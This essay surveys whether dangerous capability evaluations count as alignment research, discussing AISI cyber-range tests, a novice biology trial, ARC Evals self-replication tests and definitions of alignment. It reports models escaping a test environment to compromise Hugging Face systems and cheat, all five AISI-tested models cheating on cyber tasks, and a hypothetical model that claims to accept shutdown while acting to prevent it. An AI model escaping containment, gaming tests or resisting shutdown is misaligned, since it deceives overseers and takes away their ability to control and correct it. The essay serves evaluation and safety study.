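# Whether dangerous capability evaluations count as alignment research

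## What dangerous capability evaluations measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn from text and can write code, use software tools and work through long tasks. The companies that develop these models test them before release, as do outside bodies including the research non-profit METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape its local environment, earn money and run further AI systems. A team at the Alignment Research Center,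 which later became METR, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

An AI system is aligned when its behaviour and goals match what the relevant people intend, and alignment research aims to produce or understand that property. Some people who build dangerous capability evaluations came from alignment research. But a capability test does not in itself improve a model's goals, and a tester who wants a reliable score has to get the best performance out of the model, which is also what a developer wants. People who agree on all this still disagree about whether the tests are alignment research, support for AI governance, or in effect capability research (research that makes AI systems able to do more).

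### From threat model to threshold

Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, explained how her organisation builds an evaluation in Filan's 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. They then identify what an AI system would have to do for the harm to occur, and design a test of it that a computer can run and repeat. Barnes gives the example of a model that copies itself to machines outside its developer's control. It would need somewhere to run, and might have to find criminal groups willing to rent it servers while a government tried to stop it. Testers cannot let a model do business with criminals, so they have to use a substitute task, and any such substitute loses something of the real situation. The most faithful task might take weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars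 in computation. Evaluators therefore also want shorter and cheaper tasks, and enough of them that luck does not decide the score.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on the task through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Without it, a low score may only reflect poor testing. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to write out its reasoning. Barnes said she had no systematic way to rule out a similar discovery for later models. She did have one piece of reassuring evidence. Before GPT-4's release, her team forecast how many missed abilities the public would uncover, and the public uncovered rather few.

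The score may be a success rate, a count of completed steps or a difference in performance between people with and without the model. Its practical meaning comes from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said it will require specified safeguards. One threshold Barnes mentions is whether a model can improve the efficiency of running AI models as much as a top engineer could in a day. Setting such a threshold is hard, partly because a capable person or model can fail a task. An Anthropic engineer got no score on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. A capable model that fails such a task can look harmless.

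A threshold also has to specify an actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is made up of the money, expertise, materials and access the actor can use to reach it, and AI adds rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment gives very little help to someone without centrifuges, but it may give a good deal to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry. On this account, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on causing harm, so evaluators have to compare what the actor could do with and without the model. Many tests called dangerous capability evaluations don't make this comparison.

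### Ability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so, and most of the later argument relies on this distinction. Dangerous capability evaluations address capability. For propensity, Shevlane and colleagues propose "alignment evaluations", which other writers call propensity evaluations. These test whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or can be drawn into collusion with other AI systems.

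As a rule of thumb, the paper argues, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. A capability evaluation therefore assumes bad intent, in either the user or the model, and tests what the model could do. This is why testers often switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Refusals would lower the score without showing what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

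Evidence about capability also works differently from evidence about propensity. A single clean success proves that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the tester missed the right method. For propensity, even good behaviour in a thousand tests does not show what the model would do in a setting that nobody tried. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build. They note that a model might state that it does not object to being shut down and still act to prevent it when given a convincing opportunity.

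In CSIS's example, a model that obediently helps a malicious user can be dangerous without being misaligned, while one that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful can be misaligned without being dangerous. CSIS's example of both together is an incident from July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test of cyber-attack ability, models escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had set out to measure an ability, but it also observed the models' propensity, and did so very publicly.

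The same exercise can measure a model's capability or its tendency to break rules, depending on what the tester counts. If AISI gives a model a hacking exercise and counts the problems it solves, AISI is measuring capability. It can also count the rules the model breaks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated.

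### A simulated attack on a company network

In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports the result of testing a new Anthropic model on a cyber range. AISI uses this term for a simulated network of computers, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attack, in which the attacker starts with access to the network. This range, "The Last Ones", represents a company, and the aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses the data and describes the set-up. A standard software agent gives the model hacking tools and a loop in which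 to reason and act, and the scoring follows nine milestones along the attack. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three successes are strong evidence of ability, since an attacker who can easily start again does not need a model that succeeds every time. On a network with alarms, however, the seven failures might matter more. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered a security alert. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended enterprise systems on its own once it had access, and said it remained unknown whether the model could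 attack well-defended ones.

AISI was equally careful in interpreting a failure on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so AISI did not infer that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* soon supported that caution, reporting that by May a newer version of the same model had solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

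Later evaluations used better-defended ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and also lists two limits of the test. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or artificial, to respond to an intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The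 models might well have done better with more computation or better software, so the result is a lower bound on their ability, but it is a poor guide to their success against a company whose staff are watching for intrusions.

AISI's tests on Zero Energy did not measure how much a model adds to what human attackers can already do. Sceptics raise this point, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) records their observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The tests also did not measure what the models would do unasked. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it the access to do so, and a model that carries out such an instruction on a test network may be perfectly aligned with the people who gave the instruction.

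### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied a different threat model, in which a person with almost no laboratory experience uses a language model to help build a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked individually in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The three core tasks formed a sequence that stands in for making a virus: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA,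 and producing a laboratory virus that carries a fluorescent marker. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without. That difference narrowly missed significance. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and it did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the fact, the researchers pooled all tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

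The headline comparison leaves open the possibility that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished in either group that, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The data are evidence against a very large effect for these models and these users.

The trial's result depends on the users' skill as much as on the models. Forty per cent of participants with access to language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This is consistent with the trial's threat model, since a real novice would also be an unskilled user. But it means the result cannot be treated as an upper bound, and the researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a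 laboratory, which would make the real task harder. Written tests can give a different impression. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

The network test and the laboratory trial are both dangerous capability evaluations, but they measure different things. In the network test, AISI had experts elicit the best performance they could from a model working alone, and did not compare it with what attackers achieve without the model. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues measured how much a model changed people's performance, and left the participants to elicit its help themselves. Neither result depends on the model's goals, if it had any, provided that the model performed as well as it could when told to.

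### Three answers, and what hangs on them

The argument for counting dangerous capability evaluations as alignment research is that they help show a system is safe. Barnes told Filan that METR wants to measure whatever matters most to showing this. In 2024 that was capability, and she thought it might later be alignment or control (safeguards that would hold even against a misaligned model). While a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, people are safe from it even if its goals are bad, and capability tests show how long that remains true. Since she spoke, the tests have come to offer little reassurance about attacks on computer networks.

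Others classify the evaluations as governance work. AISI describes its work as research "to enable advanced AI governance", and Shevlane and colleagues call model evaluation "critical governance infrastructure", comparable to the tools other industries use to assess new drugs or aircraft. On this view, an evaluation provides measurements for whoever decides whether to train, release or restrict access to a model, and it need not help anyone improve a model's goals.

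The most critical answer is that dangerous capability evaluations are really capability research. Many of the arguments for this view come from Shevlane and colleagues, who nonetheless favour evaluations. They note that other developers could train their models on published test tasks, and that elicitation methods work for bad actors as well as for testers. They also say that deliberately training a model to be dangerous, even for research, is in some cases "arguably comparable" to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it.

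Funding depends on which answer a funder accepts. Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, described how her team at the foundation Open Philanthropy hesitated before inviting proposals for better measurement of what language models can do. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. To check her judgement, she wrote to 47 experienced people working on extreme risks from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. The replies show that people around the funder would not have stopped the grants, but they don't measure how much the work would speed up AI. One respondent, Jonathan Uesato, was even more confident about dangerous capability evaluations, which he considered more focused on safety and less directly aligned with advancing capabilities in general.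 *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (2026), by contrast, urges people who fund or work on evaluations to reconsider doing so.

TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that disputes over "alignment" and "capabilities" are often really about whether a researcher at an AI company deserves credit for doing good or is simply an employee. A scientist who contributes to alignment would ordinarily share methods and data, but the hazards that Shevlane and colleagues list are reasons to withhold both. They suggest that developers might tell one another only that a model has passed some high threshold, and wait until deployment to share more.

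Calling evaluations alignment research can also obscure whether researchers should prioritize them over other work. Nate Soares, another of Cotra's respondents, accepted that some visibility into capabilities was probably necessary. But he feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for reacting to a bad result. He preferred that people work on hard limits to capabilities and on alternative ways of building AI.

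## What different definitions of alignment research imply

Alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that applying the word "alignment" to research as well causes much of the confusion about "alignment research". He points out that a project can relate to alignment through its subject, its researchers' goals, their methods or its results, and people may classify it by any of these.

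Three evaluations that differ in the relevant respects are enough to compare these definitions. The first is AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The second is a trial by Hong and colleagues that gave novices in a biology laboratory access to language models. The third is a propensity evaluation, AISI's test of whether models cheat on cyber tasks.

### What the system is trying to do

The most direct way to define alignment research is by its subject, as work on making AI systems behave as the relevant people intend. How much this covers depends on what "aligned" means. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a narrow definition, calling an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it thinks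 H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano would still call A aligned, since it was trying to do what H wanted. Better information would make A a better assistant, but no more aligned. He gave the same definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP and called the property "intent alignment".

Under Christiano's definition, the network attack evaluation is clearly not alignment research. As far as anyone can tell, the model was trying to follow AISI's instructions whether it succeeded or failed, so the score measures its competence, which Christiano leaves out. The biology trial is not alignment research either, because a model that gives a novice a useless protocol in good faith is as aligned with the novice as one that gives a perfect protocol. Preventing misuse is also a separate problem under this definition.

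Christiano also separates alignment from what Nick Bostrom called the control problem, the problem of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to that problem because it tries to avoid the difference altogether. Christiano excludes techniques such as putting the AI in a very secure box. By this definition, dangerous capability evaluations also fall outside alignment, because they help people judge how much damage a system could do if its preferences were bad, and therefore how strong the box has to be, without bringing those preferences closer to the operator's.

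The cheating test comes closer, since a model that cheats may not be trying to do what the testers want. But counting broken rules does not distinguish a model that knew the testers would object from one that misread the rules, and by Christiano's standard a misreading is not misalignment. He concedes that it is unclear how to apply "trying" to an AI system. It seems to him a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective its developers optimized it for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are motivated to maximize it.

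There is a further question of whether measuring a property counts as working on it. If alignment research has to create or modify a system, the cheating test fails too, because AISI changed nothing in the models. That is a very strict reading, since a developer can hardly correct a tendency to cheat without some means of detecting it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, nonetheless come close to it. They divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and relate these areas to a rough equation:

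Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. Alignment research reduces the hazard in the model itself, such as a tendency to seek power. Monitoring research reduces exposure by identifying hazards, which Hendrycks and Mazeika say include malicious use, hidden functions and emergent goals. Under this scheme, the network attack and the cheating test are both monitoring. The two categories are not fully separate, though, because Hendrycks and Mazeika treat dishonesty as an alignment problem, and their description of research on honest AI includes finding out what a model represents as true, which is a kind of measurement.

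Other definitions by object are much wider. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide mainly for people who work on capabilities, includes in alignment work both mitigating the risks of AI and developing mechanisms to control and govern its behaviour. All three evaluations could count as alignment work under that definition. The guide also lists evaluation among the topics where alignment and capability work overlap, and one of its open questions is how to automate the discovery of new capabilities.

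Excluding misuse from alignment research is also debatable. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) asks whether people should stop distinguishing between misuse, in which humans use AI to do bad things, and misalignment, in which AI systems decide to do them on their own. Dropping that distinction would remove one reason for excluding the biology trial from alignment research. But the trial would still measure only what people can do with a model, not what the model is trying to do.

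### What the researcher is trying to do

A commenter on Ngo's post about defining alignment research proposed classifying research by the researcher's goals. It is alignment research if those goals are mainly about how to make AI systems aligned, and capability research if they are mainly about how to make systems more capable. The commenter's main aim was to persuade people to change jobs. The commenter wanted the many researchers who wonder how to design a training run that will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) to suppose instead that their colleagues succeed with roughly today's methods, and to ask whether the result would be aligned and how to make that more likely.

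A propensity evaluation fits that question well. The other two cases are harder, because people can describe an evaluation's aim more or less narrowly. Hong and colleagues wanted to know how much language models help novices in a laboratory. Described that way, their trial is neither alignment nor capability research. The commenter allowed for such work, and classed studying neural networks out of pure curiosity as basic science. But a tester may also have a more distant aim. An alignment researcher might run the network test to learn when a misaligned model could break out of its developer's systems, while a developer might run it to get an impressive number for a product launch. The tasks and scores would be identical, but only the alignment researcher's work could count as alignment research.

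Ngo's replies in the thread give examples of the same oddity in defining alignment research by its aim. Somebody might design a training run for a leading model in order to study the model for alignment purposes, and he suspected that part of Anthropic's scaling team, which works on building larger models, sees its job this way. That training run would count as alignment research. Much work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, would not, because many of the people doing it simply want to understand the networks. Ngo cited Chris Olah, who he thought had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Even after talking to Olah, Ngo could not tell how much of his motivation was curiosity and how much was concern about alignment. He thought it would be very strange if someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether Olah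 was an alignment researcher. Another participant found the same work interesting but close to irrelevant to alignment.

Ngo's broader objection is that the definition depends on researchers' motives instead of their research, and so favours an in-group. Grants, workshop places and mentoring for "alignment researchers" would go to people who express the right beliefs. He thinks communities with this kind of gatekeeping become factional, and that scientific breakthroughs have often come from people established scientists disliked. Under this definition, a security engineer who builds an excellent cyber range for evaluations but has never thought about misaligned AI would not be doing alignment research, while an alignment researcher who builds a poor one might be.

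The commenter answered that motives are easier to judge than the long-term impact of the work, because people usually state them. The commenter added that the definition was for giving advice, not for awarding grants, and that grantmakers should look at whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that knowing the tester's aim does not help a funder decide whether to pay for another cyber range.

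A definition by aim works better when it considers the project's aim and covers more than alignment. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI *safety* if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. All three evaluations qualify easily, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini list dangerous capability evaluation among the field's topics. One can still accept that the network test is safety research and deny that it is alignment research.

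### Worst cases and cognition

Ngo prefers to classify research by its character, and starts from two traits he considers valuable for preventing misalignment. One is a focus on worst cases. Most machine-learning research improves a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model expects to go undetected. He compares this with computer security, which would ideally be part of ordinary software engineering. In practice, highly secure systems are rarely built unless a team makes security its main priority.

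The other trait is a scientific approach, specifically one that favours studying cognition over behaviour. Ngo likens machine learning to the psychology of the 1950s, when behaviourists held that science could only describe patterns of behaviour. Noam Chomsky objected that patterns of stimulus and response could not explain people's ability to handle a very wide range of new sentences. Ngo expects that once an AI model behaves consistently across many tasks, it will similarly be hard to predict what it will do without studying its internal representations. He suggests that the core of the alignment problem is that nobody can deduce internal motives from external behaviour.

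Ngo combines the two traits in a grid. Its columns are average-case, pessimistic-case and worst-case research, and its rows are engineering, behaviourist science and cognitivist science. His central example of average-case engineering is scaling up models, and he counts research near that corner as capability research. He puts agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents and their goals, in the opposite corner, as worst-case cognitivist science, and counts research near it as alignment research. AI control is one cell away from agent foundations, as worst-case behaviourist science. Ngo doesn't place capability evaluations in the grid, so anyone who wants to do so has to argue from similar research that he does place.

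The network test only partly fits the worst-case column. Elicitation gives a few successes more weight than the average attempt, and the testers assumed that the model had been put to bad use, which is close to the assumption in AI control that the model itself is hostile. These similarities would place the test beside control and near the alignment corner, but Ngo is concerned with a model's worst *misbehaviour*, and AISI was looking for the best performance of a model that was following orders. The test also fits poorly on cognition, since the score came from completed steps and not from anything the testers learned about the model's internal workings. Building the tools and the loop for the model is engineering, which moves the work somewhat towards the capability corner.

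The biology trial is further from alignment research on both counts, because its participants were ordinary novices and it measured what they produced in the lab. It is not capability research either, because it did not improve any model.

The cheating test fits Ngo's definition less well than one might expect. It concerns misbehaviour, but all five models cheated, so AISI did not have to search for a rare failure, and a record of cheating does not explain what in the model produced it. These shortcomings would matter in a case that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog. A model is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in controlled laboratory settings, and the question is what would make people comfortable with deploying it widely. More tests of the same kind might only confirm that the model generally avoids these actions. Propensity evaluations become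 more like alignment research in Ngo's sense when testers search for the exceptions, or for the internal cause of the behaviour.

Ngo acknowledges that placing a subfield in his grid is inherently subjective, and a reader's review under his post gives some reasons. Research on a model's internals can be superficial, as when it shows only that changing some parameter improves performance. It is also unclear which situations the "average case" averages over. The reviewer prefers to contrast fragile methods, which work if people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, with robust methods for settings that allow no failure. Elicitation looks fragile by this standard, because testers who missed an ability can improve their methods for the next model, but this doesn't help if the ability has already caused a catastrophe.

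Ngo's definition also sets a very high standard for science. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposed that researchers who audit models for misalignment should organize their work around measurable progress. Ngo replied that "Numbers-Go-Up Science" is an oxymoron, because great science comes from new models and concepts that can't be compared quantitatively with the old ones. If so, a better score on a propensity benchmark is no closer to great alignment science than a completed attack on a cyber range. Even if that is true, someone deciding this month whether to release a model needs the scores. Ngo's grid also implies that researchers should move from scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) to agent foundations, a shift that the commenter who wanted to classify research by its aim thought unimportant and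 possibly harmful. Ngo agreed that the feasibility of a research direction should count as well.

### What comes of the work

Someone who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe may set all of these criteria aside and judge work by its effect. Work then counts as alignment research if it brings differential progress, which means improving safety more than general capability. In *AI alignment topics*, a call for funding proposals, Christiano asked for work that advances alignment more than AI in general. He also restricted the call to existential risk from AI's own irreversible and unintended effects on society, and excluded risk from AI "interacting with other technologies that pose an existential risk". A trial about making viruses would therefore have had trouble qualifying, whatever its effect on general capability.

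Hendrycks and Mazeika explain how a researcher could check for differential progress. A method may improve a safety score by making the model more capable overall, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. Since greater capability can help or harm safety, they recommend measuring changes in both. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it knows. Image models with higher accuracy tend to do this better without any special effort. Let *s* be a model's anomaly-detection score, *c* its accuracy, and *f(c)* the score that ordinary models with that accuracy usually get. A method that raises *s* only by raising *c* leaves the model about as safe as it would have been by default. Differential progress means increasing *s* − *f(c)*, which they show some methods do.

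This procedure does not work for evaluations. AISI's network test changed neither the safety nor the capability of Mythos Preview. Any effect it has depends on people, who may hold back a model after reading the result or use the methods to build a better one. Hendrycks and Mazeika, however, consider it simplistic to require that all work reduce risk directly, and they include monitoring tools, test requirements, audits and standards among the factors that make systems safer. Their X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers, covers these indirect benefits as well as the ways a project might speed up progress in general capabilities.

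The network test would get mixed answers on such a sheet. AISI's work improves monitoring and could inform standards. But one question on the sheet is whether the work facilitates research towards general goals such as planning and sequential decision making, and a 32-step attack requires both. More directly, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend clearly defensive cybersecurity projects, "such as threat detectors and not automated penetration testers". AISI's purpose was to measure a danger, but a language model that uses hacking tools in a loop is an automated penetration tester.

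The biology trial has smaller externalities. A laboratory trial with human participants is far too slow and expensive for a developer to use in training, and it is hard to see how it could speed up AI in general. Its benefit is also uncertain, because it depends on what people do with a result that was consistent with a wide range of effects. The cheating test has externalities too, since a developer who uses it to train a model not to cheat may end up with a more useful product. Ngo cites the precedent of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.

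Evaluators might avoid the problem by leaving capability work to others. Hendrycks and Mazeika give roughly this advice to safety researchers who believe they need more capable systems to study, because the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway and safety researchers can use the improvements when they arrive. For elicitation, this would mean testing models with existing tools rather than inventing better ones. These tests would understate the danger if an attacker invented better tools. How much this matters depends on how far a skilled tester can improve on published methods.

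Ngo doubts that people can classify research by its effects, because great research tends to connect subfields in ways that become apparent only as the work proceeds. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches, for example, led to principles governing all life. Interpretability can let people inspect a model's cognition and also get more capable behaviour out of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept even its agent foundations research secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities. By this reasoning, Ngo's own model of alignment research might not count as alignment research if judged by its effects.

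Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, which Ngo attributes to their different threat models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers the alignment problem very difficult, regards most existing research as useless or actively harmful, while Christiano has defended the development of RLHF and of language model agents. This disagreement matters for the network test, in which the software turns a language model into an agent. If AISI's work led to better agents, Yudkowsky would presumably consider that harmful, while Christiano might not. Most of the ways today's work might help alignment lie in the future, so people who want to believe that their project does more good than harm can usually find a story in which it does.

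### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

| Definition | Network attack | Biology trial | Cheating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| By object: making systems aligned | No | No | No, it only measures |
| By object: making systems aligned or understanding whether they are | No | No | Yes |
| By the researcher's aim | Only if the tester's aim is alignment | Only if the tester's aim is alignment | Usually |
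| By the character of the research | Partly: worst-case, but behaviour only | Hardly | Partly: misbehaviour, but no study of its cause |
| By effect | Depends on acceleration and use | Depends mainly on use | Depends on acceleration and use |

If alignment research is defined by what it studies, whether dangerous capability evaluations count depends only on the wording of the definition. Once people have decided whether measurement counts and whether alignment includes misuse, no discovery about AI progress can change the answer. Even if network tests turned out to do nothing to speed up AI and to have prevented a disaster, they still wouldn't be work on what a model is trying to do. Saying that AISI's test isn't alignment research in Christiano's sense is therefore not a criticism, and someone could say it while wanting AISI to run many more such tests.

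Applying a definition by aim requires knowing what the testers wanted, and applying Ngo's requires knowing how they worked. These facts are fairly easy to obtain, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to interpret "mainly" or "worst case". Only the definition by effect depends on whether evaluations accelerate AI and whether anyone uses the results to make systems safer. Under that definition, two projects that use the same test can be classified differently. For example, AISI might bring differential progress by privately reporting a result that leads a developer to strengthen its safeguards, but lose that advantage by publishing tasks that other developers use for training.

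People can also switch definitions without noticing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept that members of a field believe they are applying when they use a word from the concept that actually determines how they use it. An evaluator who defines alignment by a system's motives, but calls a capability test alignment research because it reduces risk, has switched from defining the field by what it studies to defining it by its effect. The choice of definition has practical consequences because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, a field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom and whom the public regards as an expert.

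TW123 would drop the label and judge research by two conditions. The research should have a chance of reducing existential risk from AI, after allowing for any harm from faster progress, and outside incentives such as the market or government should not already provide enough of it. By these conditions, the cheating test loses some of its advantage, since companies have commercial reasons to want models that follow the rules. The British government already pays for AISI's cyber ranges, though perhaps not for enough of them. A large trial with novices in a laboratory has no obvious commercial customer, so it could be a strong candidate for a grant even though it has the weakest claim to be alignment research.

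## Where research agendas, laboratories and funders place evaluations

People who disagree about the definition of alignment research still have to decide which team runs an evaluation, which chapter of a survey covers it and which budget pays for it. These decisions show how the field uses its terms in practice, and they are not consistent.

METR, an early example, began as ARC Evals, a project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes led the project, and Paul Christiano, who then ran ARC, advised it. Christiano's own definition of alignment leaves out capability tests, and ARC Evals described itself on its home page as "largely siloed from ARC's other work". The reasons for the separation may have been purely practical, since ARC Evals was testing models for Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies tend to want few people to see an unreleased system.

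### What ARC Evals expected from its tests

ARC Evals tested for self-proliferation, which it called autonomous replication. As in AISI's later tests, the model worked in a loop with software tools. Staff carried out the actions that were safe and legal, and simulated the results of the others. If the model sent an email, for example, they intercepted it and a researcher replied. They also made small changes to the prompts to see whether the model could then succeed. At the time, even the best public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards replication, although ARC Evals had not yet tried training them further to remove their weaknesses.

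None of this work changed what a model was trying to do. ARC Evals justified it as a contribution to a "safety argument", a simple, experimentally checkable case that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model's inability to replicate could be a key part of such a case. Once models could replicate, a developer would need another argument. ARC Evals' examples were that the developer had restricted the model's actions and secured it against theft, or that the model was demonstrably aligned.

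ARC Evals also hoped to encourage alignment research indirectly. It was considering voluntary safety standards, under which a model that crossed the replication threshold might have to meet requirements on security, monitoring and alignment. The alignment requirement was that the model should consistently behave as its users and developers intended, with a low risk of deceiving them. ARC Evals suggested that such standards "could increase incentives for alignment research", presumably because a company that could not meet the alignment requirement would have a commercial reason to fund the research needed to meet it.

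This is plausible, but it only works if companies accept the standards and somebody judges strictly whether they have met them. If weak evidence of alignment is enough, companies have a reason to produce weak evidence. ARC Evals had not yet decided whether to establish standards. The incentive would come from the standard, and the capability test would only determine which models the standard applied to.

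### Risk assessment apart from development

A more recent classification has much wider backing. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical AI safety research. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and AISI contributed, though these organizations may divide their own teams differently. The participants grouped the research into four areas. Risk assessment studies how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers methods for building a system that behaves as specified, and control covers monitoring and intervention once the system is in use. They made societal resilience a separate fourth area this year because misuse and malfunctions had continued to grow despite efforts to prevent them.

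The participants put dangerous capability tests under risk assessment because developers and regulators use the results to decide whether to go ahead with a system and which safeguards it needs. Their glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Measuring what a model can do neither creates nor modifies it, so it is not alignment by this definition. The participants still treated it as technical safety research, and they left policy research out of the exercise.

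The participants put both capability and propensity tests under risk assessment, so their classification doesn't support separating capability from alignment. They wanted both kinds of evidence because a system's propensities affect how likely it is to use a dangerous capability. AISI's test for cheating and its simulated network attack would therefore both count as risk assessment, while training models not to cheat would belong to a different category.

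The division is between examining a system and building one, though development also includes interpretability and verification, in which researchers check a system against its specification. If a developer has specified that its model must not cheat, a test for cheating could count as verification and so as development. The participants warned that their glossary only fixed how they were using the words. They also observed that most alignment research in practice aims at intended behaviour, because scientists know too little about what goals or values current models have, if any.

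### Technical governance and "backward alignment"

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) classifies dangerous capability evaluations as governance work. It defines its field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI" and divides it into six "capacities". The first is assessment, and others include outside access to models and the verification of developers' claims. The paper includes assessment because knowing what systems can do and what risks they pose allows governments and others to intervene more precisely. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but Reuel and colleagues found little technical clarity about how to do this comprehensively and reliably.

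They distinguish technical governance from safety and alignment because it is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". This distinction depends heavily on the word "directly", because elsewhere they say the purpose of assessment is to detect problematic behaviour before it does harm and to ensure that systems are safe. Many alignment researchers would describe their own work the same way.

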